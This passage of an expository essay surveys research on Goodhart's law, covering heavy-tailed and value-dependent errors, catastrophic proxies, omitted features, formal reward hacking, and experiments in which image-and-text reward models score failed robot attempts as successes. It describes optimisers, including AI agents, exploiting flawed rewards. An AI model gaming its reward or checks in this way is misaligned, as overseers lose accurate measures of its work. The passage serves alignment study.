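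Ordinary trade-offs can also cause extremal failures. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post that looks for the simplest model in which optimising a proxy does harm, argues that adding random noise to the goal is usually not enough to produce that harm, and proposes trade-offs instead. A nail factory judged by the number of nails it makes can often make more without making them any worse, for example by running more machines. Once it has used up the easy improvements, it can raise the count only by making the nails smaller, and eventually they are too small to use.

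A reader's comment on the post gives a numerical example in which the goal is to maximise $x + y$ over options satisfying $x^2 + y^2 \le 2$. Away from the edge of this disc, raising $x$ while holding $y$ fixed always helps, so $x$ looks like a sound proxy. The best option is $x = y = 1$, with a total of 2. An optimiser that maximises $x$ alone continues along the edge to $x = \sqrt{2}$ and $y = 0$, where the total is about 1.41, a modest loss. If the goal were the product $xy$, so that both $x$ and $y$ were essential, the value would fall from 1 to 0.

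### When errors are harmless

Even very strong selection keeps helping in some cases, so the pessimistic argument depends on assumptions that rule these cases out. Suppose the specification equals true value plus an error, $g = f + e$, where $f$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If they have the same spread, a future with a score of 6 has an expected true value of 3 and an expected error of 3. On average, half of the apparent gain is real, however high the score. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of a thousand random futures has an average true value of about 2.3, and the best of a million about 3.4.

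Independence turns out to matter less than one might expect when everything is normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let true value have variance $a$, error have variance $b$, and the two have covariance $c$. Among futures that score above a very high threshold $m$, average true value is then approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c} \cdot m.$$

They assume that $a$ is larger than $b$, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If $a = 1$, $b = 9$ and $c = -2$, for example, it is $-1/6$, and selecting for high scores makes things steadily worse. But score and true value would then also be negatively correlated among ordinary futures, and anyone who compared a fair number of them would notice.

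The normal case is reassuring mainly because, when value and error are jointly normal, the relationship between score and value follows the same straight line at the extremes as in the middle. A check on ordinary futures is then also informative about extraordinary ones, and the extremal variant cannot occur. A specification with this property would escape the argument, but assuming that a specification has it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

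### Errors with heavy tails

Extreme errors are far more common in some distributions than in a normal one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose a future's score is its true value plus an error, and true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that it exceeds 6 is about one in a billion. The chance that value and error both exceed 3 is much higher, about one in 550,000, so a score above 6 usually reflects some of each. Now suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The chance of an error above 6 is then one in 216, while the chance that value and error both exceed 3 is about one in 20,000. Most extreme scores now come from a single huge error, whose size is unrelated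 to whether the future is any good.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that under certain conditions the benefit of selection disappears completely: as the threshold for selection rises, the average true value of the selected futures returns to the average of all futures. True value and error must be independent, and true value must have a finite average. The error must be heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one, and extreme true values must be rarer than equally extreme errors by a factor that grows somewhat faster than $t$. By contrast, they prove that if the error is independent and has a sufficiently light tail, as a normal error does, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the selected futures grows without limit.

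Errors with exponential tails lie on the border between the two. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through a case in which true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Stricter selection at first raises the average true value of what is selected. After a certain point it makes no further difference, and the average stays above its starting level.

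The tail also determines how fast errors grow as the search gets bigger. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tails with a parameter $\theta$, which is 2 for a normal distribution, 1 for an exponential one and below 1 for heavy tails. The largest of $n$ draws grows at most in proportion to $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from a thousand draws to a million doubles $\log n$, so this bound rises by a factor of about 1.4 for normal errors and 4 when $\theta$ is one half.

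Even a high correlation between score and true value gives limited protection against heavy-tailed error. If the error follows a power law, as in the $1/t^3$ example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can become counterproductive when the selected fraction is smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is that correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are rough guides for a true value with a fixed range. In one of their examples, where true value also had a power-law tail but a lighter one than the error, the harm began only at about the top one in four million. If true value has the heavier tail, strict selection works very well.

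El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on that measure, but its true satisfaction was 986. The highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the version with the highest measured satisfaction can have low true satisfaction even when the two are strongly correlated overall.

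"Catastrophic" in the title of the paper by Kwa and colleagues means that optimising brings no benefit, not that the outcome is as bad as possible. How bad the outcome is depends on what an average option is like. The average is an ordinary answer if the options are ordinary chatbot outputs, but if they include every way matter could be arranged, almost none of them contain any people. The theorem supports the 2012 thread's claim that an imperfect goal is essentially arbitrary, but only when the errors have this shape.

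Heavy-tailed errors would be hard to detect in a small test. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-$N$ selection with several kinds of error and up to 512 candidates. One kind had a tail that was only just heavy, so average quality must eventually return to its starting level as $N$ grows, but it was still rising at 512 candidates.

### Errors that depend on true value

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify what can happen without that assumption. In the benign form of Goodhart's law, score and value become uncorrelated among the top scorers but true value still rises to its maximum. In the weak form it stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" and "strong" for a correlation near zero and a negative one.)

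Dependence between error and true value can produce the strong form. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value cannot go below zero and large errors tend to occur where true value is small. Selecting for high scores then drives average true value to zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the usual rule that heavier tails are worse depends on error and true value being independent.

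El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which average true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. At every level of true value, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so the specification is unbiased and, as measured by variance, equally accurate about good and bad futures. The only difference is that the error's tail is slightly heavier for worse futures. This result is closer to what the pessimists in the 2012 thread had in mind than a return to the average is.

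A strong search can also fail when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true value is normally distributed and the error is also normal when true value is between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. Nearly all extreme scores then come from the mediocre futures in that range, because only they have errors. Kwa and colleagues say that average true value tends to 0 as selection becomes stricter, but the limit works out to 1, because the better of these futures need a smaller error to reach a given score. Either way, the gain is limited, whereas with independent normal errors it would keep growing. Gui and colleagues prove a related result for true values within a fixed range. If errors are normal but their spread varies with true value, a large enough search ends up at the true value where the spread is widest. If that value is low, the search does worse than picking at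 random. In one of their simulations with this type of failure, the score's rank accuracy, a standard measure of how well it orders answers, was still 0.828.

Dependence may matter more than heavy tails in practice. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, although their tests could not rule out rare extremes. Yet other researchers had found that quality declined when they optimised hard against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think dependence probably explains this, because whatever causes a large error in a reward model may also be something people dislike. Gui and colleagues found that, in real sets of answers, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation.

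There is some reason to expect the harmful sort of dependence between error and true value in goals that people write by imagining outcomes. People correct the errors they find in how a goal scores the futures they picture, so the errors are probably larger for appalling futures that never come to mind. Some of these errors will make a bad future score too low, which does no harm because the optimiser ignores it, but others will make a bad future score too high, and a strong search selects those futures. This is still only a plausible guess, because nobody has measured how errors in real goals vary with true value.

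## How accurate a specification has to be

A strong search does harm when it finds a future whose score is much too high. Whether it can find one depends on how large the specification's errors get and where they occur, which a single accuracy figure may not show.

### When every error is small

Suppose that the score of every available future is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Maximising the score then costs at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value, compared with the best available future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a short proof. If $x_f$ is the future with the highest true value and $x_g$ is the one with the highest score, then

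$$f(x_f) \;\le\; g(x_f) + \varepsilon \;\le\; g(x_g) + \varepsilon \;\le\; f(x_g) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use the limit on errors, and the middle step holds because nothing scores higher than $x_g$. On a ten-point scale, a specification that is never wrong by more than half a point therefore loses at most one point.

This result does not depend on the number of futures or the optimisation pressure, so the guarantee is the same for a search through ten billion futures as for a search through ten. A limit on the largest error also rules out heavy-tailed errors. The commenter in 2012 who expected a slightly worse world was therefore right only about imperfect functions whose largest error, over everything the optimiser can bring about, is small.

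The bound covers both meanings of similarity because it applies to any score. A similarity score may run from 0% to 100% rather than from 0 to 10, but stretching or shifting all the scores together does not change which future ranks first, so we can first rescale them to fit true value as closely as possible. Rescaling cannot correct a wrong ranking, however. If the wax figure on the pavement (true value 0) matches the picture better than the real rescue (true value 10), then on any scale the errors on those two futures add up to at least ten points, so at least one of them is five or more. The same goes for a distance score that ranks the explosion above the fireman. One such misranking is enough to show that the specification has a large error, however accurate it is on other futures.

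Sienicki and Sienicki add that the guarantee is only as relevant as the evaluation and the set of options it covers. It provides no safety if the evaluation doesn't properly represent severe outcomes. Even with a sound evaluation, a loss of $2\varepsilon$ has to be tolerable. On a scale from the worst conceivable future to the best, the gap between ordinary life and a disaster might be a small fraction of the range.

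### When errors are small on average

Nobody can observe the largest error over every future within reach. What a person can observe is the error on the futures they consider, or the average error on a sample. We can work out how much an average guarantees. Let $D(x)$ be the chance that a random check picks future $x$, and let $a$ be the average error under those chances. The error on $x$ cannot exceed $a/D(x)$, because otherwise $x$ alone would push the average above $a$. Repeating the steps above limits the loss to

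$$\frac{a}{\min\big(D(x_f),\, D(x_g)\big)}.$$

With an average error of 0.001 on a ten-point scale, the loss is at most 0.1 if the checks sample $x_f$ and $x_g$ at least one time in a hundred each. If they sample the winning future only one time in 10,000, the limit rises to ten points, the whole scale. If they could never have sampled it, the average error sets no limit. Considered futures are a sample of this last kind, because a future the person failed to picture had no chance of being included. A learned score with a low test error has the same problem wherever its test data are thin, and a strong optimiser may well choose a future from such a region.

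Checking a sample of futures can bound the error on all of them if we assume that neither $f$ nor $g$ changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance between futures. The error on an unchecked future then exceeds the error on the nearest checked one by at most $2K$ times the distance between them. With a single feature that runs from 0 to 1, eleven evenly spaced checks put every future within 0.05 of a checked one. With twenty features, a grid with the same spacing has $11^{20}$ points, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$. This method is therefore practical for a thermostat and perhaps for a small machine, but not for complete histories of the world.

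### One wrong score

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how strict a test of a specification must be to rule out disasters. In their scenario, researchers train an agent whose specification $g$ is certain to pass some test of closeness to true value $f$, then deploy it to optimise the world.

Their definition of an optimiser is broad. It is any procedure that takes a specification $g$, a set of starting chances $p$ for all futures, and a level of power $k$, and returns new chances. It must meet these conditions:

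- At zero power, the chances stay as they were.
- More power never lowers the average score.
- As power grows without limit, the chance of a score above any given level short of the maximum approaches 1.
- As power grows without limit, the average score approaches the maximum.

When scores have an upper and a lower limit, as they do in all the theorems, the last two conditions are equivalent. The Boltzmann optimiser, which follows the formula behind the trick answer in the previous section with $k$ equal to $1/\lambda$, meets the conditions. So does a procedure that directly selects one top-scoring future.

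A proxy is catastrophic in their sense if every such optimiser, whatever probabilities it starts with, drives average true value down to that of the worst available future as its power grows. This is much worse than the return to an average future that Kwa and colleagues had called catastrophic. A graded version requires that average true value end up at or below some level $\eta$. Both definitions depend on which futures are available, so a catastrophic proxy does very little harm if the worst available future is a delivery van taking a slow road.

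The simplest test counts errors. Let the world have a finite number $|X|$ of futures, with true value and score both running from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (perfect), and suppose the test guarantees that $g$ differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of them. If the futures differ in value and none is perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}.$$

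One wrong score is enough. The proof reuses the construction from the first section, but gives the worst future a score of 1 and leaves all the other scores correct. If $\beta$ is any smaller, the test allows no errors.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Two trains are approaching. Unnecessary turns slow the trains down, and they crash if both turn.

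| Setting of the switches | True value $f$ | Score $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Someone could check all the settings if there were only four, but thirty switches have more than a billion, too many to verify by random checks. If there are $N$ settings, an inspector needs roughly $3N$ random checks without finding an error to be 95% confident that fewer than one setting in $N$ is wrong. Inspecting every setting once would take only $N$ checks.

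Counting errors can also make a good specification look bad. One that gives every future 90% of its true value disagrees with $f$ almost everywhere but still picks the best future. The railway score is dangerous because its one error is as large as the whole scale, which makes the $2\varepsilon$ bound useless.

The position improves if people regard some futures as perfect. As long as $f$ takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can then pass only when

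$$\beta \ge \frac{\text{number of perfect futures} + 1}{|X|}.$$

A catastrophic proxy has to lower the score of every perfect future as well as raise that of the worst, because any perfect future that kept its score of 1 would tie for first place, and some optimiser might settle on it. If 100 of 1,000 futures are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 101 futures, so a test that allows errors on 10% would exclude it. But the same test would still pass a specification that scores the worst future 1 and every other future correctly. The worst future then ties with the 100 perfect ones. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from equal chances will choose the worst future about 1% of the time, and an optimiser that breaks the tie in some other way might always choose it.

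Both theorems are about agreement between $g$ and $f$, since the test compares their values in each future. A similarity score that passed the test would be no safer for having passed. But the theorems do not show that a similarity score can fail in this way, because the function in the proof does not measure resemblance to anything a person would picture.

### A spike in a continuous world

Errors confined to single points might be an artefact of treating the world as a list, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by $n$ quantities, each between 0 and 1, such as the positions of many atoms in a box. True value and the specification must both vary continuously and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The test is less strict about small errors. For a future drawn from some sampling distribution, the chance that $g$ and $f$ differ by more than $\alpha$ must be less than $\beta$.

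They prove that a catastrophic proxy passes this test for every $f$ and for every positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, however small. The proof builds one in steps:

1. Trim the extremes of $f$, raising the very lowest values slightly and lowering the very highest, by no more than $\alpha/2$. No future now has a score of 1.
2. Pick a future $b$ with a true value of 0. Add a spike there, so that the score rises steadily to 1 as futures get closer to $b$.
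3. Add a downward spike to 0 at some other future, so that the scores still use the whole range.
4. Narrow both spikes until the chance of sampling a future inside either is below $\beta$.

The specification now passes, and $b$ is its only maximum. Because $f$ and $g$ are continuous, futures very close to $b$ have scores near 1 and true values near 0. As power grows, all the probability concentrates near $b$.

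Checking the worst future, $b$, directly does not help much. If the test consisted only of checking $b$, a proxy that passed would have to be about right at $b$, so it could not drive true value all the way to 0. But a proxy could still pass with a spike right beside $b$, so some passing proxies would drive true value below any given positive level.

Requiring specifications to be smooth would not necessarily exclude the spike, because in a world with many quantities a spike can be gentle and still be missed by sampling. Suppose $b$ is at the centre of a world with 100 quantities and the spike extends a distance of 0.5 from it, just touching the edge of each quantity's range. The spike then occupies about two parts in $10^{70}$ of the volume. A test that samples evenly will in practice never land in it, even though the score rises gently towards $b$. This follows from the geometry of high-dimensional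 space rather than from anything in the paper.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the spiked function as "not particularly natural" and expect that, with a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the specifications that training might produce. One candidate would favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make any given function's probability arbitrarily large or small. The theorems therefore don't establish whether training favours harmless errors. They do establish that no pass mark on tests like these, however high, can show by itself that a specification is safe to optimise without limit. Cross and colleagues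 recommend designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from a top-scoring fraction of actions.

### Goals that leave something out

When people state a goal, they are more likely to forget something than to write a railway score with one absurd entry. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission. It represents a future as a list of features that people value, where more of each is better. Resources are limited, and every feature uses some of them. The specification depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. Every feature has a minimum value.

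They first prove that if the optimiser settles on a final outcome, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little without reducing the score, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the score includes. That would raise the score, so the optimiser could not have settled on that outcome.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Designers who specify only revenue and engagement will get about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.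 In the paper's simulation, true value rises at first and later falls below where it began.

The second theorem gives a condition under which an omission can lower true value arbitrarily far. The condition, compactness, is roughly that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or takes true value below any given level. This is true, for example, when every feature has diminishing returns and the resources needed for each further increase do not shrink toward zero. Compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete specification eventually brings true value to or below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough minimum.

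The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines this condition with a smaller example. People value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, so true value is $x + y$. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best outcome has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the specification counts only happiness, and the optimiser moves to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but rises slightly, from 4, if it started with 2 of each.

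The example satisfies compactness from either starting point, so the condition is too weak to guarantee that people end up worse off. In the second world they don't, because beauty can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −5, the optimiser would give up five more units of beauty to gain about 0.07 units of happiness, and true value would end up at about −0.7. The theorem's conclusion holds only if the minimums are low enough, and in any particular case they may not be.

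Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it excludes every true value function with a lower limit. Compressing the happiness-and-beauty total into a range between 0 and 1 keeps all outcomes in the same order. The optimiser then behaves exactly as before and people regret the result just as much, but compactness no longer holds. The failure apparently doesn't depend on how bad things can get in principle.

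He proposes two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every outcome with the highest attainable true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Since unlimited optimisation drives all omitted features to their minimums, it then misses the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Unlimited optimisation then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

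A world that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty satisfies both Minimal Balance and Actual Balance, while a world that starts with 2 of each satisfies only Minimal Balance. Actual Balance requires only an order of better and worse, not numerical values, and that order may be incomplete.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the result will be bad, but it is useful because people can often judge whether it holds without a full account of what they value. They can ask whether losing all of something the specification leaves out would be worse than today, whatever they got in return. Losing all breathable air clearly would be. Neth also measures the loss from simplifying the specification as the gap between the best attainable outcome and the one the specification selects. In his example that gap is about 2.4, so it would be worth giving up to that much value to measure beauty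 as well.

These results have two limits when applied to real optimisers. They describe where optimisation ends but not how soon the losses begin, and they assume that lowering an omitted feature always frees something the optimiser can use. A nail factory has no use for the resources that go into poetry, so leaving poetry out of its target does no harm. The omission would matter if the optimiser could turn almost anything into nails.

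The theorem about minimums does not carry over directly to similarity scores, because it requires a score that keeps rising with every feature it counts, and a similarity score stops rising at a perfect match. Suppose the picture in the example shows 3 units of happiness and nothing else. Any amount of beauty from 0 to about 3.6 is compatible with a perfect match, and nothing pushes it towards 0, so the amount will be whatever is easiest to produce. But if the picture shows 5 units of happiness, which is more than anyone can reach, the optimiser gets as close as it can and again sacrifices all the beauty. An incomplete picture is therefore more dangerous when it also shows more of a feature than can be achieved.

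### Goals that get the trade-offs wrong

Neth notes that a proxy could include every feature but weigh them in the wrong proportions. Cross and colleagues study this case. They require the specification, like true value, to increase with every feature people care about, but they allow it to trade one feature against another at different rates.

Optimising a specification of this type always leads to an outcome where no feature can increase without another decreasing, or as close to one as the optimiser can get. Economists call the set of such outcomes the Pareto frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attainable outcomes are bounded, some specification of this type drives true value to $\eta$ or below exactly when the frontier contains an outcome that bad. They give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and whose goal includes both the number of meals served and customer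 satisfaction. One specification that rises with both has as its best outcome the largest possible number of meals and no satisfaction.

The theorem also bounds the loss, since no specification of this type can do worse than the worst point on the frontier. How bad that point is depends on the available choices. In the disc example from the previous section, if neither feature can fall below zero, no point on the frontier loses more than the modest amount lost by maximising $x$ alone. Moderate errors in the specification lose much less. Weighting $x$ twice as heavily as $y$ gives a total of about 1.90, compared with a best of 2.

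The same mistake in a specification can lose much more value on one frontier than on another. Suppose people value $2a + b$ and the specification is $a + 2b$. If one unit of resources can be divided freely between $a$ and $b$, people would put it all into $a$, for a value of 2, while the optimiser puts it all into $b$, for a value of 1, which is 50% of the best attainable value. If the frontier is a quarter circle instead, the optimiser keeps 80%. The optimiser can reach the lowest true value attainable only if the set of attainable outcomes is unusual. The set must contain at least one outcome that is neither better on every feature nor worse on every feature than any other. Cross and colleagues regard such sets as possible but not very natural.

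Here $f$ and $g$ must agree in direction, meaning that both must rise when any one feature rises. Most similarity scores lack this property because they fall again once a feature exceeds its level in the picture. They have it if the picture is better in every respect than anything attainable, since an outcome can then get closer to the picture only by having more of something good. The optimiser then ends up on the frontier, at a point determined by how the score weighs a shortfall in one feature against a shortfall in another.

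### Agreement about every choice

If an optimiser can choose an outcome outright, as assumed so far, a specification that ranks all outcomes correctly is safe. Real agents choose actions with uncertain results, and for them a correct ranking is not enough. In the fire, distance from the building correctly ranked the three futures considered: the fireman's rescue (40 metres, true value 10), the neighbour's rescue (15 metres, true value 7) and death inside (5 metres, true value 0). Even if no other futures are possible, maximising average distance can lead to the wrong choice. An even chance of the fireman's rescue or death inside has an average distance of 22.5 metres, so the optimiser will choose it over the neighbour's rescue, although its average true value is only 5, against 7 for the neighbour's rescue.

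*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies how often such reversals occur. It compares policies, which are rules, possibly random, for what an agent does in each situation. A reward function gives the agent points for each action in each situation, and a policy's value is the total the agent can expect from following it. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and changing to a policy with higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

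"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is one point for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the true reward, although some sets tie on one measure and not on the other.

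This holds only for a robot that never acts at random. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and clean nothing else. This policy's average score is half a point on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen scores zero on the proxy and one point on the true measure. The measures now rank these two policies in opposite orders, so the proxy has become hackable.

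Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of a true reward and a proxy is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, an unhackable pair is either trivial, meaning that one of the rewards gives every policy the same value, or equivalent, meaning that both rewards put all policies in the same order. For policies that can also depend on the agent's past, the proof starts with an unhackable pair that is not trivial. Some policy is then best by both rewards and another is worst by both, and mixing the two in different proportions produces every value in between. For any other policy, one mixture equals it on true reward and one equals it on the proxy. If these mixtures differ, a third mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which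 makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, the two mixtures are therefore the same for every policy, so both rewards put the policies in the same order.

Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not help, but considering only a finite set of policies does. Skalse and colleagues show that for a finite set there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent, though their statement of the result needs a small correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action. With only two policies, for example, another reward function can keep their order, reverse it or make them tie, and none of these gives an unhackable pair that is neither trivial nor equivalent.

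The result is about agreement in ranking, but it also applies to similarity whenever an agent receives a similarity score as its reward. A coarse score can rank a gamble and a certain outcome in the wrong order even if it never reverses the order of two situations. Suppose three situations have true rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0, and a pass-or-fail match scores them 1, 1 and 0. An even chance of the first or the third has a true expected reward of 0.5, which is better than the certain 0.4 of the second. The match gives the gamble an expected score of 0.5 and the second situation a score of 1, so it ranks them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues use a similar case, with a smooth curve as the true reward and a step function as the proxy.

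"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" describes its own definition as "arguably too strict". The definition counts any reversal in how the proxy and the true reward rank two policies, however small. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to come across. The paper's example is that a robot learning to wash dishes will hardly solve climate change along the way. Optimising a hackable proxy may also lead to no hacking. If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the bedroom 1.5 and the attic 1, a proxy that gives each room one point is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone. A robot with time for all three rooms will still clean all three, which is the best result on either measure. More generally, a specification within $\varepsilon$ of true value on every policy is almost always hackable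 in this sense, but maximising it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value.

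## Similarity scores and learned rewards as objectives in practice

Experiments add to the proofs about what an optimiser could do with an imperfect specification. They show what optimisers have done with the specifications people use when they cannot write a rule by hand, such as scores for how well a scene matches a description and models trained on people's choices.

### A robot that learns to match a sentence

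Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with little more than a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used CLIP, a pair of neural networks that learned from a large collection of captioned images. One network turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) and the other does the same for an image. Training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the caption belongs to the image. The robot's reward in situation $s$ is the cosine similarity between the vector for the goal sentence, $t$, and the vector for the current camera image, $v(s)$:

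$$R(s) = \frac{t \cdot v(s)}{\|t\|\,\|v(s)\|}.$$

The reward is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This is a similarity score, and the sentence represents the desired outcome.

The simulated humanoid learned to kneel, stand up, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, each with a success rate of 100%. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts and never at "arms crossed" or "standing on one leg". One of the researchers judged 100 attempts at each task, counting an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. For each task, they tested the version with the highest similarity score, so selecting by similarity produced the pose described in the sentence in five of the eight tasks.

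Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. The other two failures are better evidence about the score. A robot with its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish the two poses.

The score also responded to features irrelevant to the task. With the simulator's original graphics, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%, although the sentence and the robot's body had not changed. The researchers tried to remove such influences with a second sentence, "a humanoid robot", which described the scene without the goal. They gave more weight to the part of the image vector that lay along the line between the two sentences' vectors. This brought the scores for kneeling closer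 to human judgements. But the line may leave out something relevant, so they made the strength of the correction adjustable.

Larger versions of CLIP gave better rewards. Agreement with human labels improved smoothly across four sizes, while success at kneeling jumped from 0% with the three smaller models to 100% with the largest. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also reports that larger models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents, in two other visual settings. These results support the hopeful side of the argument, but the humanoid could only move its own body in front of a fixed camera, and it had no wax figure to put there. Rocamonde and colleagues left it to later work to study how such rewards hold up under stronger optimisation.

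### Images that score well and look like nothing

An optimiser that can set an image's pixels directly has far more freedom than a robot in front of a camera. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a classifier would assign to a given category. They found images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that the classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

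Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and each weight is either $w$ or $-w$ for some tiny $w$. Changing each number by 1% of its range in a random direction typically moves the score by about $3.9w$, because most of the changes cancel. If the optimiser instead raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative one, the score rises by about $1{,}505w$. The second change moves the score 388 times as far, but looks no larger to a person. Neural networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but they often behave like one over small changes. An optimiser can add up many such changes without producing a recognisable object.

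Nothing in a classifier's training prevents this. The training images are photographs, so training teaches the network to tell photographed objects apart but hardly constrains its score for an image that no camera would produce. The photographs correspond to the considered futures. Testing the classifier on more photographs would not reveal the problem, because almost none of them lie in the direction that the optimiser takes.

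Newer image-and-text models have been a popular source of rewards for robots, but the robot experiments do not show whether these models still accept meaningless images, because a robot can only produce views of physically possible scenes. Its mistakes therefore look like ordinary failures, and the experiments show that newer models still count some of these failures as successes.

### Opening the wrong drawer

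A false positive is a failure that the reward scores as a success. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) argued, with experimental support, that false positives are more common than false negatives in rewards from image-and-text models and may harm learning more. The model's vectors only approximate what happened, so the vector for a sequence of actions can be close to the vector for the instruction even when the actions don't carry it out.

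More recent systems usually show a model a video and ask whether the robot succeeded, or how far it got. These models still make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on, but only two out of five to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed. *VLAW* (2026), which presents a method for training robots partly in a learned simulation, reports that its reward model answered "yes" too often. Accepting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the number of false positives in a sample of 40 hand-labelled attempts.

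False positives matter more once a robot trains on them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a recent image-and-text model's judgement of success as the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs. In an example they examined, the model had classified the task as complete while the arm was still picking up the nut. To fix this, they used a second model to rewrite the first model's instruction repeatedly, until the first no longer classified unfinished stages of three to ten expert demonstrations as complete. Training then worked better on a range of tasks, including one with a real robot. However, the rewritten instruction has only been checked against stages of a competent attempt, and a robot learning by trial and error will produce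 other scenes.

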